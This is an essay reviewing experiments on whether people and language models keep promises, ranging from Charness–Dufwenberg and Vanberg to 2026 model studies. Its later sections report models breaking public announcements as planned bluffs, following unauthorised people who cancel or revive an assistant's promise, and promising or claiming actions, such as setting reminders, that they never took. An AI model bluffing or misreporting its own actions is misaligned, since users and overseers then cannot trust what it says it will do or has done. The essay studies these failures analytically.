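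## Do people and language models act differently once they have promised?

To find out whether a person or a language model has anything like a breach penalty, researchers have to watch what they do after promising, because nobody can inspect a person's penalty and current language models have no line of code that states one. Counting kept promises isn't enough, because the people who promise to help may be the ones who would have helped anyway. The most informative experiments vary one thing at random, such as whether the promiser still faces the person he promised, or how much that person expects of him.

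### Breaking one's word or letting someone down

Suppose the early farmer turns up in the second week, although he has no reputation to protect. Economists have proposed two motives. On the *commitment* explanation, he dislikes breaking his word, so he has a breach penalty. On the *expectation* explanation, he dislikes letting people down (*guilt aversion*), and his promise matters only because it has led the late farmer to count on him. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on similar expectations, but guilt aversion is a claim about motives.

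The two explanations make different predictions when somebody else has raised the late farmer's hopes. Suppose the early farmer's brother told her that the early farmer would come, without asking him first. If the early farmer only dislikes letting people down, he has as strong a motive to go as if he had made the promise. If he only dislikes breaking his word, he has no such motive to go, because he never gave it.

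### Messages between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested guilt aversion on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They paired strangers for a single game. Player A decided whether to enter a partnership, and player B decided whether to roll a die for A's benefit.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
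| A goes in, and B rolls | $12 with a 5/6 chance, otherwise nothing | $10 |
| A goes in, and B doesn't roll | Nothing | $14 |

A roll pays A $10 on average, so both players rank the outcomes as the two farmers do. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B rolled, because a roll can also leave A with nothing.

Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to a roll, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. If B doesn't roll, A gets 10τ dollars less than B thinks A expected. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B, so B will roll if this is less than the 10 B gets from rolling, that is, if γτ is more than 0.4.

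A promise can lead B to roll by raising τ. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 50%, B will roll only if γ is above 0.8. If a promise raises that figure to 80%, B will roll if γ is above 0.5. The promise changes only B's belief about what A expects, while B's sensitivity to guilt stays the same.

In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The share of Bs who rolled was 44% without messages and 67% with them. When staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, the share was 25% without messages and 49% with them. The As also went in more often when they could receive a message. Two straightforward maximisers would have ignored the messages, because words don't alter the payoffs. Messages from A to B did not make B more likely to roll.

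Of the Bs who promised to roll, or said they would, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have written this but didn't. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, since the Bs chose whether to promise. The gain of 23 or 24 percentage points from allowing messages is a safer measure, although it includes the effect of everything else the Bs wrote.

The Bs who rolled thought that the As had expected it more, as guilt aversion predicts. In the $5 game with messages from B, they guessed on average that the As put the chance of a roll at 73%, while the Bs who didn't roll guessed 45%. But this doesn't show that the belief caused the choice, because someone who has decided to roll may assume that other people can predict it.

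Charness and Dufwenberg also argue against explaining their results by a fixed dislike of lying. They say it couldn't explain why beliefs and choices were correlated even among Bs who had sent no message, and that it would apply to bluffing in poker, which nobody feels guilty about. The first point is a good reason to think that a dislike of lying isn't the whole explanation. The poker example is weaker, because a bluff isn't a promise, and a person could bluff happily but still hate to break her word.

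The Bs might have kept their promises to impress the experimenters, so *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. So these students, like the farmer who is leaving for Florida, seem to have had some motive other than their reputation.

In the other follow-up, *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a bare promise or nothing at all. People then behaved much as they did when nobody could send messages. This is some evidence against the idea that saying "I promise" is enough to change what a person wants. Perhaps a ready-made sentence doesn't feel like giving one's word, or perhaps the sender knows that the recipient doesn't believe it.

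### Giving the promiser a new partner

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two motives. He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs of them exchange short written messages. Neither partner knew yet which of them would choose whether to roll, and most promised to roll if chosen. The computer then picked one person in each pair to decide and gave half of these deciders a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else.

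The deciders knew whether they had a new partner and could read that partner's earlier conversation. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so a partner who had received a promise expected just as much whether the decider was a stranger or the person who had made it. The amounts were the same as before, in euros.

| Deciders who had promised to roll | How strongly they thought the partner expected a roll (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
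|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| New partner, to whom someone else had promised a roll | 0.76 | 54% |
| New partner, to whom nobody had promised a roll | 0.62 | 52% |

The first two groups of deciders thought their partners expected about the same of them, but those who faced the person they had promised were much more likely to roll. Among the deciders with new partners, those whose partner had received a promise thought more was expected of them but were hardly more likely to roll. Both results favour the commitment explanation.

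Judging by these percentages, the promise made the difference for roughly a fifth of the promisers, who gave up €4 only for someone they had made a promise to. A little over half gave it up even for a stranger they had promised nothing, and the remaining 27% broke their word.

Chatting alone doesn't seem to explain the result by making people kinder to those they chatted with. Deciders who had chatted without promising rolled for 52% of their original partners and about 55% of new ones. But these deciders were fairly few and had chosen not to promise.

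Promising didn't make people more generous in general either. Once they had new partners, those who had promised behaved much like those who hadn't. If promising changed what the students wanted, the change was narrow, as MacIntosh thinks it should be, and concerned only the person who had received the promise.

### Changing what the other side expects

In Vanberg's experiment, new partners who had high hopes had them because someone else had made them a promise. The deciders may not have felt responsible for those hopes, and might have cared more about hopes they had raised themselves.

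Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, therefore kept each person who made a promise paired with the person who received it. They had 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a game in which a sender could write to a recipient, who then chose whether to take part. The computer then selected either a reliable device, which gave the sender a 5/6 chance of being able to pay the recipient, or an unreliable one, which gave the sender a 1/6 chance.

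Both players knew which device was in use, but only the sender knew whether he could pay. If so, he could give the recipient up to $12, at a cost to himself of up to $4. A sender who could pay had therefore made the same promise with either device, but the recipient had high hopes of being paid with one and almost none with the other.

Senders who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among senders who had promised nothing, the difference between the two devices was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about meeting expectations their own promises created.

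The effect is real but small. Senders gave only 60 cents more with the reliable device than with the unreliable one, although a recipient who was sure that the sender would pay in full if he could would expect $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Each sender stated what he would do with both devices, which may have led some to think that their answers should differ. Ederer and Stremitzer mention a study that found similar results when each person faced only one device.

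The idea that expectations matter *only* after a promise is less certain. People who promise may already be more prone to guilt, and the experiment wasn't designed to rule this out. The reliable device's effect was also not significantly larger after a promise than after idle chat, although it was larger than when the sender had written nothing.

### The same test with the opposite result

In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) added Vanberg's partner switch to the original Santa Barbara game. 226 students in Rome each played ten rounds. Only B could send a message, and any switch took place after A had decided whether to go in.

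Among the Bs who had promised, 74% rolled when they kept the same partner, 70% when they had a new partner who had received someone else's promise, and 59% when the new partner had received none. The difference between 70% and 59% was statistically significant, but the one between 74% and 70% was not. So in Rome, the partner's expectations affected whether Bs rolled, and who had made the promise hardly mattered.

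Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the Jena students were honouring informal agreements. Either student might become the decider, and they could write back and forth, so they could agree on something like "I'll roll if you will". In Rome, only one player could ever roll, and the other couldn't reply. The explanation is sensible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that students in Jena and Rome may follow different norms. In an earlier experiment closer to Vanberg's, they got results like his, which suggests that his finding wasn't due to chance.

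The Rome figures also show why it is risky to compare people who promise with people who don't. When B had a new partner to whom nobody had promised anything, 59% of the promisers rolled, compared with 39% of the others. The promisers seem to have been more willing to help from the start. In Jena, where nearly everyone promised, there was no such difference.

In the harvest case, one farmer has to act first and only the other can cheat, as in the Rome experiment. But the early farmer's promise is half of a bargain, like many of the promises in the Jena experiment. The evidence therefore gives the late farmer some reason to expect that an ordinary person in the early farmer's place would come, but it doesn't settle whether he would do so to keep his word or to avoid letting her down.

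### A new preference or a recognised obligation?

Vanberg describes his result as evidence that people have a preference for keeping promises, and also that a promise creates an obligation to a particular person. He adds that people may keep promises to avoid guilt on either explanation, but that the explanations differ over whether people feel guilty because they have disappointed their partner or because they have failed to do what they owed the partner.

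A student who wants to keep her word and one who thinks she owes her partner a roll will both roll for the partner they promised, and both may refuse to roll for a new one. Raising the €4 they gain by not rolling wouldn't show which motive a student has, because people can weigh an obligation against money just as they weigh a preference.

It is harder still to show that the preference is *new*. In Jena, 79% of the messages contained a promise, which is more than we might expect from people who had always hated breaking their word. But students who meant to roll anyway, or who didn't mind breaking their word, would promise just as freely.

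None of these experiments let partners release the deciders from their promises, which would have helped to separate promise-keeping from plain generosity.

### Models told what they had announced

Language models, which are programs trained to produce text, now act as agents that negotiate and carry out tasks. In the following studies, the models' trained parameters stayed the same when they promised, unlike the goals of the imagined machines that rewrite their own. The promise was only part of the text the models read before acting. At most, it could bring out a tendency they already had from training.

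*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reports how nine models played six one-shot games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. Each model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then privately chose an action.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and differed little between groups of three, four and five players.

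Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The models hadn't made any promises themselves, so it would be misleading to say that they broke more than half of their promises. Shi and colleagues argue that models which abandon assigned announcements would probably abandon their own too, but this doesn't follow, because a person can reasonably disregard a promise that someone else made in her name. The prompt also told the models that their goal was to maximise their payout, which amounts to asking them to act as straightforward maximisers.

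Many of the departures also did no harm. In one of the games, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and effort costs money. Suppose you announce an effort of 5 and another player announces 0. If that player does as announced, your effort costs you $10 and helps nobody, so it makes sense to drop to 0, but this still counts as a departure. Models took 72.9% of the chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the chances to gain by harming it.

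Shi and colleagues had another model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no sign that the model recognised it was departing from its announcement. This is weak evidence about what the models had taken into account, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

The most serious limitation for this question is that every scenario included an announcement, so we can't tell whether announcing an action made the models any more likely to take it.

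### Models that write their own announcements

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had the models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds of the same six games in groups of five. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

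How often a model kept its word depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in the game about the lowest effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. A fixed penalty for breaking one's word could produce some variation like this, because the temptation to break it differs between games.

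But in most of these departures, the model was bluffing rather than giving in to temptation after a sincere promise. In the conditions where models broke their word most, they had already written the intended departure in their private plan more than 90% of the time. The early farmer can't bluff. GPT-5.2 came closer to his predicament in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its departures were in its plan.

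The private plans need careful interpretation. A model's written plan may not reflect how it makes its choice. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The model also saw its plan again just before its final choice, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan.

Two models can depart from their announcements at similar rates and still behave in opposite ways, as happened in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. Everyone does better if all order the cheap dish than if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both departed from their announcements almost every time. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned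 almost 3 each.

In a dining game that mixed Claude and GPT agents, both at first tended to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They had become honest by changing their announcements to match their orders. If announcing had worked like a breach penalty, they would have changed their orders instead.

A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as mere talk. That is possible, but Llama had also ordered the cheap dish when surrounded by Llama agents that announced the expensive one, so it may just tend to order cheaply whatever the others say.

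Newer models have replaced many of those tested in the April and July studies. By December 2026, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The studies' percentages may not apply to them, and Shi and colleagues warn against using the July figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive people.

### Who may cancel an assistant's promise?

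Two studies from October 2026 deal with everyday promises, where the assistant gains nothing by breaking its word. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts an assistant in a simulated workplace chat with a whole team. For example, Alice asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Later, someone says not to bother. Only Alice, or a person she or the assistant's operator has authorised, can release it from the promise.

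Wei and colleagues wrote the promise into the chat themselves, so they tested how models treat a promise, not whether models make one. In the runs reported below, the assistant had no instructions about who may cancel a request.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled it | Acted although the person it had promised had cancelled | Dropped the promise, without checking, on the word of someone with no right to cancel |
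|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-9B seems to have lost track of Alice's cancellation. It typically acknowledged her message but booked the room anyway a few turns later, when the agenda was final. Four of the five models that Wei and colleagues tested stopped making this mistake when they kept a running list of their commitments.

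The larger models had the opposite problem. When a colleague of Alice's told them directly to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83% of the time. Dropping the promise then is like going home because a passing neighbour says the late farmer no longer needs help. GPT-6.1 Sol did better when the colleague only hinted that it should cancel, and usually asked Alice first.

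Most models also let a bystander revive a promise. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in at least two thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Wei and colleagues added one sentence stating the principle that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only she, or someone she names, can release the assistant from it. With this sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrongly dropping promises fell from 28% to 7%, and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 64% to 37%. The sentence barely affected how often the smaller models carried out promises that Alice had cancelled. To avoid that mistake, they needed a record of whether the promise was still in force.

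These failures tell us little about whether a model has a breach penalty, because the model had no incentive to break its word. They do show that reliability takes more than the right motive. An agent that hated breaking promises would still be unreliable if it lost track of what it had promised or to whom.

### Promises that nobody could keep

A chatbot may promise to remind you about the rent tomorrow morning even though it runs only when you write to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave 293 requests for later action to four fairly small models with publicly downloadable weights: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol.

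When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, the four smaller ones failed in 45.9% of replies. In most of these failures they promised something they couldn't do, and in the rest they reported an action they hadn't taken, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

An automated checker produced these figures, and it sometimes counted a reply as a failure when human readers did not. After allowing for all such disagreements, Tang and colleagues put the smaller models' rate at 31.5% or higher. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its low rate.

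Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the smaller models that they would not run again until the user wrote cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. Instructing them never to promise what they had not arranged lowered the rate by 40.6 percentage points. However, in a version where the models could schedule tasks, this instruction also made them refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones lowered the rate by 42.5 points and caused fewer needless refusals.

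The chatbot without tools can't keep its promise to remind the user about the rent, whatever the penalty for breaking it, because it won't be running when the time comes. With a scheduler, it can keep the promise, but only if it sets the reminder in the same reply. The smaller models usually did this, but after excluding replies that mainly asked for more details, Tang and colleagues found no scheduled task for 7.6% of the promises that needed one.
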